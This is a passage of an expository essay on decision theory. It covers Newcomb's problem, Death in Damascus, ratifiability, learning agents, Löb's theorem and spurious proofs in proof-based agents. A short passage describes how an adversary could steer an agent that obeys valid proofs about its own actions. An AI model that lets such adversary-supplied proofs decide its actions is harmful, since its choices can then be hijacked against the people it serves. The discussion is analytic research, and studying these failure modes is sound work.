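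Each visitor has a best constant, and the TDT visitor finds hers. The programmer's test also shows why comparing their winnings is misleading. The two visitors choose from different tables, even though the program's text is the same for both. A claim that one theory beats another needs a stronger condition than the ban on reading code, namely that the table from constants to payoffs is the same for the agents being compared. Unlike Newcomb's problem, drnickbone's problems fail this condition.

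The stronger condition is principled but may be hard to check. A predictor might run something equivalent to TDT without referring to TDT by name, and no general procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

The programmer's version keeps much of the critic's original principle. The agent's mind still affects her payoff only through what agent() returns, so any two agents who would return the same answers get the same money, whatever their motives, beliefs or reasoning. The critic's ideal agent is the special case in which world() calls the function once, when she acts. In Newcomb's problem, world() calls it twice, and in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, world() calls it once for each prisoner.

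A two-boxer can accept this description and still refuse to replace both calls with the same constant. She holds the first call fixed and varies only the second, as Gallow's Chloe does when she compares winnings within a column. She still agrees with the follower of TDT that the two calls will in fact return the same answer, but they can count on this only because the calls have the same input. If the predictor announced its forecast before the agent chose, the second call would have an input that the first lacked, and it could return a different answer.

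## Predictions that the agent can learn and defy

Another argument uses announced forecasts to argue that contradictions follow if an agent's mind affects the world other than through her acts. Suppose that a predictor that is never wrong tells an agent which hand she is about to raise, and that she has resolved to raise the other one. She will then falsify any prediction it announces, which contradicts the assumption that it is never wrong. The same problem can arise without a predictor if the agent's own expectation that a bell will ring stops it from ringing.

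To see what the argument needs, treat the agent's response as a function *g* that takes a forecast and returns an act. A forecast *x* is correct when g(x) = x, that is, when *x* is a fixed point of her response. With two acts there are only four possible responses:

| Her response | Told "left" | Told "right" | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Left | Left | "Left" |
| Always right | Right | Right | "Right" |
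| Goes along | Left | Right | Either |
| Does the opposite | Right | Left | None |

A forecast influences an agent who follows it as much as one who defies it, but any forecast given to the follower comes true. An influence outside the act is therefore not enough to produce a contradiction. The influence must also form a loop with no fixed point, meaning that no forecast would come true once the agent learned it.

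Even then, an agent who always defies the forecast and a predictor who always announces a correct one are impossible only in combination. Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, describes a switch that anyone could build. You bet $1 to win $10,000 if you predict which way it will go, but you have to reveal your prediction to the device, which then does the opposite. Someone who kept her prediction to herself could predict the switch without difficulty.

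Ismael's other example is a computer that stores every known fact. A user asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Either answer would be false. The computer doesn't lack information, since another computer could answer correctly and so could this one at any other time, and its circuits work normally. The limit is on what it can truthfully report about its own output while producing it. If the user asks instead whether the answer will be "yes", either answer would be true.

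### Is Newcomb's problem incoherent?

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, nobody tells the agent the prediction, so she can't deliberately defy it. Some people have still argued that the scenario contradicts itself.

The simplest argument against the nearly always correct predictor in Newcomb's problem is that players could toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. If they all did, a predictor that couldn't work out how the coins would land would be right no more than about half the time. Such a predictor therefore can't forecast every possible player, but it might still forecast the players it actually meets, most of whom don't toss coins. For those who do, the problem only needs another rule, such as Nozick's, under which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

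Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, finds a hidden relative of the Liar paradox, which comes from the sentence "This sentence is not true". He reduces the problem to two statements:

(a) I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.

(b) The demon predicts whatever I choose.

If an agent always defies the forecast and the forecast is always correct, then she chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses. That is impossible, but Newcomb's problem assumes only that the forecast is correct. Nothing in the story makes the agent defy it, and the payoffs give her no reason to. A causal agent takes both boxes whatever she believes about the forecast, so "both" is a fixed point, meaning that a forecast of "both" stays correct even if she learns it.

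Slezak also proposes staging the problem in a laboratory. The brain activity behind a voluntary movement begins about 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of deciding, so a computer connected to electrodes on her scalp could fill the opaque box, or leave it empty, in that interval. Slezak thinks this would present exactly the same choice. If he is right, the problem can actually occur, so its description can't be contradictory. His diagnosis applies more narrowly, to the attempt to use a forecast of your own decision as a premise in making that decision.

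thiagovscoelho (2026), in *Newcomb's problem is incoherent*, argues more carefully, from four assumptions about the agent:

1. She knows that the predictor is accurate.
2. She knows that she will do whatever she thinks best.
3. She knows which choice she thinks best.
4. She doesn't know what the predictor forecast.

If the agent thinks it best to take one box, she knows that she will, and so knows that the predictor foresaw it. The four assumptions therefore can't all be true. thiagovscoelho thinks that a story without all four is not truly Newcomb's problem.

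The inference is sound, but the usual story doesn't require all four assumptions to hold at once. The agent doesn't know which choice is best while she is deliberating. Once she knows, she may infer the forecast. Neal's condition for a proper Newcomb problem allows this, since it forbids only clues to the forecast other than her own choice.

A two-boxer who infers that the opaque box is empty still takes both boxes. For a one-boxer, thiagovscoelho says, knowing the forecast seems to make taking both boxes the better choice again, so her conclusion would undermine itself. This follows only if she holds the forecast fixed while she imagines changing her mind. A causal agent holds it fixed but a follower of TDT does not, so the argument presupposes the causal agent's method.

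### Two transparent boxes

A prediction is harder to deal with when the agent can see it. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent.

Suppose the predictor puts a million dollars in the second box if and only if the agent will take that box alone. Some agents would take both boxes if they saw the million, and only the second box if they saw it was empty. The predictor can't be right about them. Other agents would take only the second box if they saw it was full, and both if they saw it was empty. Either prediction would be right about them, so the rule doesn't determine what the predictor puts in the box.

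Yudkowsky and Soares use a different rule. The predictor fills the box if and only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind *when she sees that both boxes are full*. If the predictor is perfect, each plan then has a definite result:

| If she sees both full | If she sees the second empty | Second box | She wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one | Takes both | Full | $1,000,000 |
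| Takes both | Takes one | Empty | $0 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Empty | $1,000 |

The loop has gone because the forecast concerns her response to one particular sight, whatever she ends up seeing.

For anyone who finds the second box empty, though, the predictor has forecast her choice in a situation that never arises. The forecast can still be right about what she would have done. To make it, the predictor only has to give an accurate model of her the information that both boxes are full, which may be false, and see what the model does. In programming terms, it calls agent("both full"). A pilot in a flight simulator likewise responds to an engine fire that isn't happening, and her response shows how she would deal with a real one.

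Suppose now that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that the agent would take both boxes if she found the second empty. The functional agent compares the possible outputs for the input "both full":

take one: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box, even when she can see the million. Causal and evidential agents compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes, so they nearly always find the second box empty. As with the hitchhiker, it is less clear what Yudkowsky's original version of TDT recommends.

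Yudkowsky and Soares admit that most people think it rational to take both boxes. They reply that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where the rescue corresponds to the million and the fare to the abandoned $1,000, and that many of the same people think the hitchhiker should pay. They add that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold before entering the room, because if she couldn't see the boxes she would take only one and probably be rich. Neither point will persuade someone who also thinks the hitchhiker shouldn't pay.

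In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe an agent who receives a prediction by letter. She has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A truthful and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to ask her for $1,000. He explains that he sent the letter because either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't.

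Given the letter, paying is excellent news, so an evidential agent pays. To see what that costs her, let *t* be the probability of termites. With a perfect predictor, the expected losses are

pay on receiving the letter: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

refuse: t × $1,000,000

Her policy determines when she gets a letter, and has no effect on whether she has termites. Causal and functional agents both refuse.

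### Beliefs that change the chances

In these cases the agent responds to a forecast by acting. In *Rational Feedback*, the philosopher Grant Reaber studies a loop in which the agent does not act. He imagines a mind reader who measures a person's credence that an event A will happen, which is their degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the credence is *c*, the mind reader then sets the chance of A to *f(c)*, and the person knows what *f* is.

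Reaber argues that a rational credence must be a fixed point of *f*. He relies on Lewis's Principal Principle, which in rough form requires anyone who knows the chance of an event to have a credence equal to that chance. Suppose that her credence P(A) is *c*, and that she knows this about herself. Then

P(A) = P(A | P(A) = c) = P(A | the chance of A is f(c), and P(A) = c) = f(c)

The first step holds because she knows her own credence, the second because she knows how the mind reader works, and the third by Lewis's principle. If f(c) differed from c, she would give A one probability while knowing that its chance was another. Reaber thinks the same requirement applies if a reliable predictor forecast her credence and set the chance beforehand, as in Newcomb's problem.

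Some functions have many fixed points. In one of Reaber's stories, the king of Mars makes a captive his "adviser". Each morning the captive studies a prisoner's file, and the king has the prisoner executed with a probability equal to the captive's credence that the execution will happen. Here f(c) = c, so every credence is correct. Reaber suspects that the rules of rational belief don't determine which one the captive should have. He suggests that after enough mornings, the captive might come to think of himself as simply deciding what happens to each prisoner.

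Other functions have no fixed point. Suppose the mind reader sets the chance to 0.9 if the credence is at most one half, and to 0.1 if it is higher. No credence is then rational. Reaber calls this a theoretical dilemma and considers several ways out, such as a rule to get as close to a fixed point as possible. That rule fails if f(0) = 1/2 and f(x) = x/2 for every x above 0, because the agent can make the gap between credence and chance as small as she likes, but there is no smallest gap. Reaber also objects to the rule because even a small gap makes no sense to someone who knows both numbers.

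In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie discussed a related case, in which a proposition is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below one half. Her error is the squared distance between her credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), added up for the proposition and its negation. If her two credences add up to 1, as probability theory requires, her smallest possible error is 0.5, which she gets by giving one half to each. If she gives one half to the proposition and 1 to its negation, the proposition is false and her error is only 0.25. Caie concluded that rationality might sometimes require credences that break the laws of probability. Most philosophers would rather keep the laws, even though the agent must then accept the larger error.

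### Forecasts of probabilities

Theorists have long known how to restore the missing fixed point. As Reaber recounts, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in 1954 whether anyone could publish a correct election forecast if voters would react to it. Herbert Simon answered that year that it was possible if the reaction was continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never made the result jump. Suppose that voters favour the underdog, and that a candidate forecast to win a share *x* of the vote wins 0.6 − 0.2*x*. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would win only 48%, but a forecast of 50% would be correct.

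The same reasoning covers any continuous function *g* from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself. The difference *g*(*x*) − *x* can't be negative at 0 or positive at 1. Since it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in the interval, and *g* has a fixed point there. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

A forecast of "left" or "right" has no middle values, so the theorem does not apply to the agent who does the opposite of what is forecast. If the predictor instead announces a probability *p* that she will raise her left hand, and she responds by raising it with probability 1 − *p*, then a forecast of one half is correct. But the predictor is now forecasting a probability rather than the act itself, and unless it can foresee her random choice, it will be right about which hand she raises only half the time.

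Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano applied this idea in 2015 to programs that can ask about themselves. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer in general. A reflective oracle takes a number *p* and a program, which may itself consult the oracle. It answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and "no" if the probability is less than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

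A program can ask an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to randomise. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of answers works for all programs at once. Agents with access to such an oracle can therefore predict one another, and themselves, without contradiction.

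### Death in Damascus

The best-known decision problem with a loop of this kind comes from Gibbard and Harper. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death chose his city yesterday, based on a perfect prediction of where she will be, and she dies if they are in the same place. She values her life at $1,000.

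Let *s* be her credence that she will stay. Because Death predicts perfectly, *s* is also her credence that he is in Damascus. A causal agent calculates

U(stay) = 1,000 × (1 − s)

U(flee) = 1,000 × s − 1

If she is 90% sure that she will stay in Damascus, staying is worth 100 and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 899, so she leans towards fleeing. As she grows more confident that she will flee, her probability of staying, *s*, falls and Damascus looks safer. The two options are equally good only when *s* = 0.5005.

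James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have both argued that causal deliberation should end at this point of balance. Joyce thinks she may then choose either option, while Arntzenius thinks the theory determines only what she should believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that she picks at random in proportion to her credences, by a process Death can foresee. On that assumption, she always dies, and just under half the time she also pays $1 for the journey. A functional agent expects to die in Damascus if she chooses to stay, and in Aleppo with a dollar less if she chooses to flee, so she stays.

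Arif Ahmed's variant makes the disagreement matter more. Fleeing is now free, and someone offers to sell her, for $1, a coin toss that Death can't predict. If she uses the coin to pick her city, she survives half the time, which is worth 500 − 1 = 499. A causal agent declines the coin and dies, because she calculates values for staying and fleeing that always add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is worth 500 or more. A functional agent buys the coin, because she compares 499 with the 0 she expects without it.

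This looks like a serious failure of CDT, though it depends on an assumption that Schwarz identifies in *Dicing with death*. When the causal agent ends up exactly undecided, something other than deliberation has to break the tie. Ahmed supposes that Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin. If Death could predict neither, the agent would survive half the time without spending the dollar.

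Soares and Levinstein have another variant in which no tie arises. She can go to Damascus or Aleppo for nothing, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501. Wherever Death is, a causal agent calculates that Olympus is worse than either city:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
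| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

So she goes to one of the cities and gets 0. But Death will be wherever she goes, so she can only get the outcomes on the diagonal of the table. A functional agent picks the best of these and climbs the mountain for 500. The causal theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the climber gave up 500 she could have had by going anywhere else that day.

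### Ratifiable choices and what learners find

A choice is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has made it, no other act would have been better. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a test of rational choice. It is the stricter condition that no rule could meet in the two-button problem, where the agent could not randomise. In Death in Damascus, only the balanced mixture passes the test, because whichever city the agent has chosen, she would do better in the other. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes, since someone who has decided to take one box would get $1,000 more by taking both.

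Randomising thus gives the causal agent a stable end to her deliberation, but it is hard to say why she should do it. At that point both acts have the same expected utility, so she has no more reason to toss a coin than to pick a city outright. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, reviews various attempts to justify choosing at random and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

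Simple learning programs arrive at ratifiable choices without any theory of rationality. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn by trial and error in settings where rewards depend on the learner's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each act, as well as on the acts themselves. In one example, a self-driving car always drives cautiously. Other drivers learn this and cut in front of it, which they would not do if it were cautious only on some days.

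"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" considers value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly take the act with the highest estimate. Its main theorem concerns learners whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such a learner's policy does converge, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that every act the learner still takes has the highest expected reward given that policy.

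In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability *p* with which the learner takes one box. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The policy as a whole earns the most, 10, when *p* = 1. But at every value of *p*, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. If its policy settles, it settles on taking both, which earns 5.

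The result depends on the learner continuing to try alternatives and assigning values to acts. If it stopped trying alternatives, it could keep one-boxing because it would never discover the extra 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies instead. These learners come to prefer the policy with the highest expected reward, which here is one-boxing. The difference between the two kinds of learner resembles the one between CDT and TDT. A learner that values acts makes the same comparison as Gallow's Chloe.

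Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy. Learners may still fail to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a learner that always chooses the act with the highest estimated value, except in increasingly rare experiments, can't converge, because it never chooses between the two cities with equal probability. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Learners that shifted more gradually towards the better-looking act reliably found this policy, provided they sharpened their preferences slowly enough.

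That isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix the acts evenly, but learning pushes the policy away from that mixture whenever it comes close. They proved that a wide class of learners almost surely never settles there. They simulated learners playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The learners kept moving between the three acts in longer and longer cycles.

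### Where randomising doesn't help

A fixed point is no longer guaranteed if the response jumps, as it does with Reaber's mind reader, who switches from 0.9 to 0.1 as soon as a credence passes one half. Such a mind reader needs to tell a credence of exactly one half from one that is higher by any amount. Reaber points out that real measurements are never that exact, and that an inexact measurement turns the jump into a gradual change. Bell and colleagues make a similar point about programs. It may be impossible to extract an agent's exact probabilities from its code, and anyone who estimates them by running the code many times will respond continuously.

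Reaber doesn't think this removes every difficulty. He describes a crude brain scanner that starts to glow when the agent's credence in A rises to somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8, and stops only when her credence falls to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.2. The scanner pops at an unannounced moment and stops responding. The chance of A is about 0.1 if the scanner is glowing at that moment, and about 0.9 if it isn't. Suppose it is dark. The agent reasons that A is likely, her credence rises, and the scanner lights up. Now A looks unlikely, her credence falls, and the light goes out. Her credence may swing back and forth until the pop. The scanner doesn't measure anything precisely, but its state depends on her past credence as well as her present one, so no single function takes her present credence to a chance.

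A predictor can also penalise randomising. Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin. Someone who tosses a fair coin therefore wins $500 on average, less than the $1,000 she would get by firmly deciding to take both boxes.

Suppose that Death does something similar. Fleeing is free, Death goes to each city with the probability that she will go there, and he fines her $10,000 if she leaves anything to chance. If she mixes the cities evenly, she survives half the time, and her expected payoff is $500 − $10,000 = −$9,500. If she settles on one city, she dies and gets $0. The even mixture is still the only ratifiable policy. Once she has adopted it, she owes the fine whichever city she ends up in, so neither city is better. If she had settled on one city, she would have done better in the other. A follower of TDT who compares the policies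 by the payoff she would expect from each settles on one city and avoids the fine.

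## A decision rule that refers to itself

A follower of TDT compares policies by the payoff she would expect from each, so she has to reason about the output of her own reasoning before she has finished it. Her rule must therefore refer to itself. Sentences that refer to themselves can lead to contradictions, as the Liar sentence does, so it is fair to ask whether the rule makes sense.

### The formula and its symbols

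Yudkowsky wrote the rule down in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. With the notation tidied up, it reads:

argmax(A) Σ(O) Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

A is one of the agent's possible acts, O is a possible outcome, and Utility(O) is how much she values that outcome. Philosophers use the arrow □→ to mean "if this were so, that would be so", and P is the probability that O would come about if this computation yielded A. The expression after the upright bar is what she takes as given, which is everything else she knows about the world, including the state in which her computation started. Σ sums utility times probability over all the outcomes, which gives the expected utility of A, and "argmax" returns the act with the highest expected utility.

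A causal theorist could accept nearly all of this but would write "I do A" instead of "this computation yields A". The words "this computation" refer to the evaluation of the formula that contains them.

Yudkowsky's formula has the agent suppose each possible output of this computation in turn and calculate what would follow. The agent doesn't need to know the actual output to do this. If it were programmed to find that output by running the computation, each run would require another, and the program would never finish.

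### Programs that contain their own description

The agent still needs a way to refer to her computation from inside it. Yudkowsky describes the formula as a Gödelian diagonal, because Kurt Gödel solved a similar problem when he constructed a sentence of arithmetic about its own unprovability. Programmers call their version of the trick "quining", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It also works in English:

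> Write these words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write these words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who applies the instruction to the quoted words gets an exact copy of the whole text. The text contains half of itself in quotation marks, along with the instruction for producing the rest. It doesn't contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

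The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result of this kind in 1938, his second recursion theorem. For any task a program can perform on the text of a program, there is a program that performs it on its own text. To see why, let F be the task, such as "find this text in a model of the world and work out its best output". For any program q that takes a text as input, let s(q) be the text of a program that runs q on q's own text. Now let r be the program that takes a text q, works out s(q) and performs F on the result. The program we want is s(r). It runs r on r's own text, so it works out s(r), which is its own text, and performs F on that.

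Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this theorem for FDT, where the agent's model of the world includes a variable whose name depends on the model. They call this self-reference harmless because the agent can have a variable for her output without knowing its value. A person can likewise write "let *n* be the product of 678 and 987" without doing the multiplication.

So self-reference alone doesn't make the formula defective, but the formula isn't an algorithm until someone explains how to calculate the probabilities after the arrow. In his 2010 manuscript, Yudkowsky postpones the formal algorithm, saying that he wants to add significant steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. He planned to justify these steps with a worked example, but the manuscript ends without the example or the algorithm. He almost certainly didn't mean the ordinary test of ratifiability, since only two-boxing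 passes it in Newcomb's problem.

FDT leaves a similar gap, because someone has to supply its diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a "true" operator, which would take any logical sentence and adjust the agent's probabilities to a scenario where the sentence holds, but they could not say how to define such an operator.

### An agent who knows that she picks the best

The trouble starts when the agent uses what she knows about her own rule to work out what an act would lead to. The AI researcher Gary Drescher gave Yudkowsky a simple example, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent can choose among acts A1, A2, A3 and so on, and each act is worth its number. Her builders have wired her to take whichever act implies the most valuable set of facts. She looks at A7 and correctly gives it a value of 7. Then she considers A6:

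1. Suppose I choose A6.
2. I always choose an act that is at least as good as any other.
3. A7 is worth 7.
4. So A6 is worth at least 7.

But A6 is worth 6. Each step follows from the ones before, and the contradiction arises because she won't choose A6. If she accepts the conclusion, she may take A6 because she thinks it is just as good.

People make the same inference about others all the time, and usually they are right to. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rational agent who can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If an onlooker learns that she took the $1, he may conclude that someone nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. That is a sensible explanation of her choice, but it would be a poor reason for her to take the $1.

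Yudkowsky replied that Pearl's surgery keeps a TDT agent from making Drescher's mistake. When she sets her output to A6, she cuts the arrows leading into that node, including any from the workings of her own formula. She can then infer what A6 would lead to, but not what must have made A6 look attractive. He suggested that decisions may need surgery because a formula that tried to infer the causes of its own output might never finish.

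Drescher agreed that TDT avoids the mistake. He had meant the example only to show that a theory must specify what to hold fixed when an agent imagines acting otherwise. In his own proposal, meta-circular decision theory, the agent chose which facts to leave out of her reasoning, then used the same method to review that choice, repeating this until the review changed nothing. Yudkowsky objected that the result depends on where she starts. If she starts from CDT, she may settle on the crippled form of TDT that a causal agent would write for herself, and further review won't change it. Drescher conceded that his proposal was too simple to be correct.

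Surgery is a good answer to Drescher's example, but only if the agent already has a diagram that separates the consequences of her output from its causes. Some researchers hoped to do without a diagram by having the agent prove what would follow from each act. This would automatically account for every copy of her in the world, however the world's program was written, but a proof can also use facts about the agent herself.

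### The five-and-ten problem

A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and an agent who wants only money may take one. Demski and Garrabrant use this choice to show how an agent that reasons by proof can go wrong. They write both the world and the agent as programs that can refer to each other's code:

```
world():
    return agent()

agent():
    search through all proofs up to a very great length
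    if a proof shows that 5 leads to x and 10 leads to y, with x > y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10
```

If the search goes on for long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though $5 isn't better than $10 and one would expect the search to fail.

The reason lies in how logic treats the word "if". A statement of the form "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. When X is false the whole statement counts as true, whatever Y may be. Now consider this statement, P:

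"If agent() is 5, then world() is 5, and if agent() is 10, then world() is 0."

Suppose that P has a proof within the agent's reach. Then:

1. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and returns 5.
2. The world returns whatever the agent returns, so it returns 5. The first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't return 10. The second half of P is therefore true as well, because its "if" part is false.
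4. So P is true.

Logicians in this field use the term "spurious proof" for a proof that taking $10 would yield nothing. The proof contains no mistake, because the agent takes the $5 as a result of it, and that choice makes the proof valid.

So far this shows only that a proof of P would make P true. Many statements would be true if they had a proof, but have none. To show that P has a proof, Demski and Garrabrant use a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

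### Löb's theorem

Most people would say that any statement they can prove is true. Löb showed that a formal theory can prove "if P has a proof in this theory, then P is true" only when it also proves P. The theorem covers any theory that can prove basic facts about its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be written as numbers, so PA can be used to reason about both.

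The proof of the theorem uses the same trick as quining to construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then P". Assume that the theory proves "if P has a proof, then P".

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then the theory proves "if L has a proof, then P". It can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L has one. Putting these together, it proves P.
2. The theory can follow step 1 itself, so it proves "if L has a proof, then P has a proof".
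3. By the assumption, it also proves "if P has a proof, then P". So it proves "if L has a proof, then P", which is L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 1 so does P.

In the five-and-ten problem, the argument that P is true if it has a proof used only the code of the two programs. That argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. An agent that searches for long enough finds a proof and takes the $5, so more time to think doesn't help.

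Demski and Garrabrant admit they rigged the example slightly, since their agent returns 5 when it finds a suitable proof and 10 by default. A more even-handed agent could look for any proofs about what the two acts yield, starting with the shortest, and take the better act. In this simple world it would take the $10, because the legitimate proofs are very short. But a spurious proof can be short too, and it doesn't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If someone rewrites the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the agent may find a spurious proof first.

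An adversary could also supply a spurious proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts proofs from an outside source. It checks each proof, acts on it if it is valid, and otherwise solves the problem by its own methods. A malicious source can still mislead it with a proof that passes the check. An agent that obeys any proof about what it will do is even easier to steer. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains, proving that such an agent will take an act would make it take that act. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists for any act.

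### Defying one's own proofs

One repair is for the agent to do the opposite of what she can prove about herself. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev used this in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where the agent follows three steps:

1. If the theory proves that she will not take some act, she takes it at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act, she looks for a proof that the act leads to a particular payoff.
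3. She takes the act with the highest payoff.

People call step 1 the "chicken rule" because the agent plays chicken with the universe, threatening to take any act that she proves she won't take. If her theory is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, she never carries out the threat, because doing so would mean the theory had proved something false.

This removes the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The theory can prove from the world's code that taking $10 leads to $10. If it also proved that taking $10 leads to nothing, the two results together would prove that she doesn't take the $10, and step 1 would then make her take it. A sound theory therefore has no such proof, and she takes the $10. The same argument shows that she takes one box when the predictor runs her code, since the theory can prove from the world's code that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both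 leads to $1,000.

The agent therefore provably chooses the best act, provided that her theory is sound and can prove from the world's program alone what each act would lead to. This result covers Newcomb's problem with a simulated agent and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. However, a program that searches for a proof finishes only if there is one, so to know that no proof exists, the agent needs a halting oracle, which can tell whether any given program would ever finish. The rule also looks like deliberate sabotage of her self-knowledge, and nobody has shown that an agent free to rewrite her own code would keep it.

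In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (2018), an online instalment of Demski and Garrabrant's essay, Garrabrant adds that the rule was designed for an agent whose theory contains every consequence of what it proves. An agent that proves statements less systematically might prove "I take the $5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". This would not trigger the rule, but the agent could still use the longer statement to complete the spurious argument.

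*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* also connects this kind of defiance with the "troll bridge" problem. In a version for Slepnev's agent, crossing a bridge safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10. A troll will blow up the bridge if she crosses because of step 1. If her theory proves that crossing leads to −10 and she still crosses, she must have done so because of step 1, since crossing looked worse than staying, and the troll blows up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore make this true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. So she stays put, although with a sound theory she would never have crossed because of step 1.

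### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent with no separate chicken rule. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in that order, it checks for each act whether PA proves that the act leads to that outcome, and it takes the first act for which PA proves this.

In one of their examples, a researcher has a copy of the agent's code and a computer virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. PA proves that a policy of refusing leads to the agent's best outcome, which is to lose nothing. It doesn't prove this for a policy of paying, because the researcher would then release the virus, so the agent refuses.

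This agent is guaranteed to get the best outcome that PA can prove follows from any of its acts. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the analysis behind this guarantee. Suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't take some act. PA would then also prove that the act leads to the best outcome on the list, since an "if" statement with a false first part is true. The agent would therefore stop at the top of its list and take either that act, which is impossible if PA is sound, or another act that leads to the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA can't rule out any of its acts and there are no spurious proofs of this kind.

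A version with a time limit needs no oracle. In *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the agent looks for proofs that an act leads to *at least* a certain payoff, and takes the act with the highest minimum it has found. If its theory is sound, it gets at least that much. In the five-and-ten problem, it soon proves that taking the $10 leads to at least $10. It could then take the $5 only if it had proved that doing so also leads to at least $10. But it would get only $5, so its theory would have proved something false, which a sound theory can't do. A spurious proof that the $10 is worthless does no harm, because the agent uses only the highest minimum it has proved for each act and ignores any proof that the act leads to less.

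Both guarantees hold only if a useful proof exists. In a world with random events, there may be no act that provably leads to a particular outcome. PA may also be too weak if other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example of an agent that chooses badly because it relies on a weak theory. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 always pays 5. The agent takes act 1 if PA proves that it leads to 10, and otherwise takes act 2. Mathematicians have no serious doubt that PA is consistent, so act 1 looks better. But suppose the agent takes act 1. Then PA has proved that act 1 leads to 10, and by following the agent's program it can also prove that the agent takes act 1. So PA proves that the payoff is 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's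 second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove this only if it is inconsistent, in which case act 1 pays 0. This whole argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves that act 1 leads to 0. The agent takes act 2 and gets 5.

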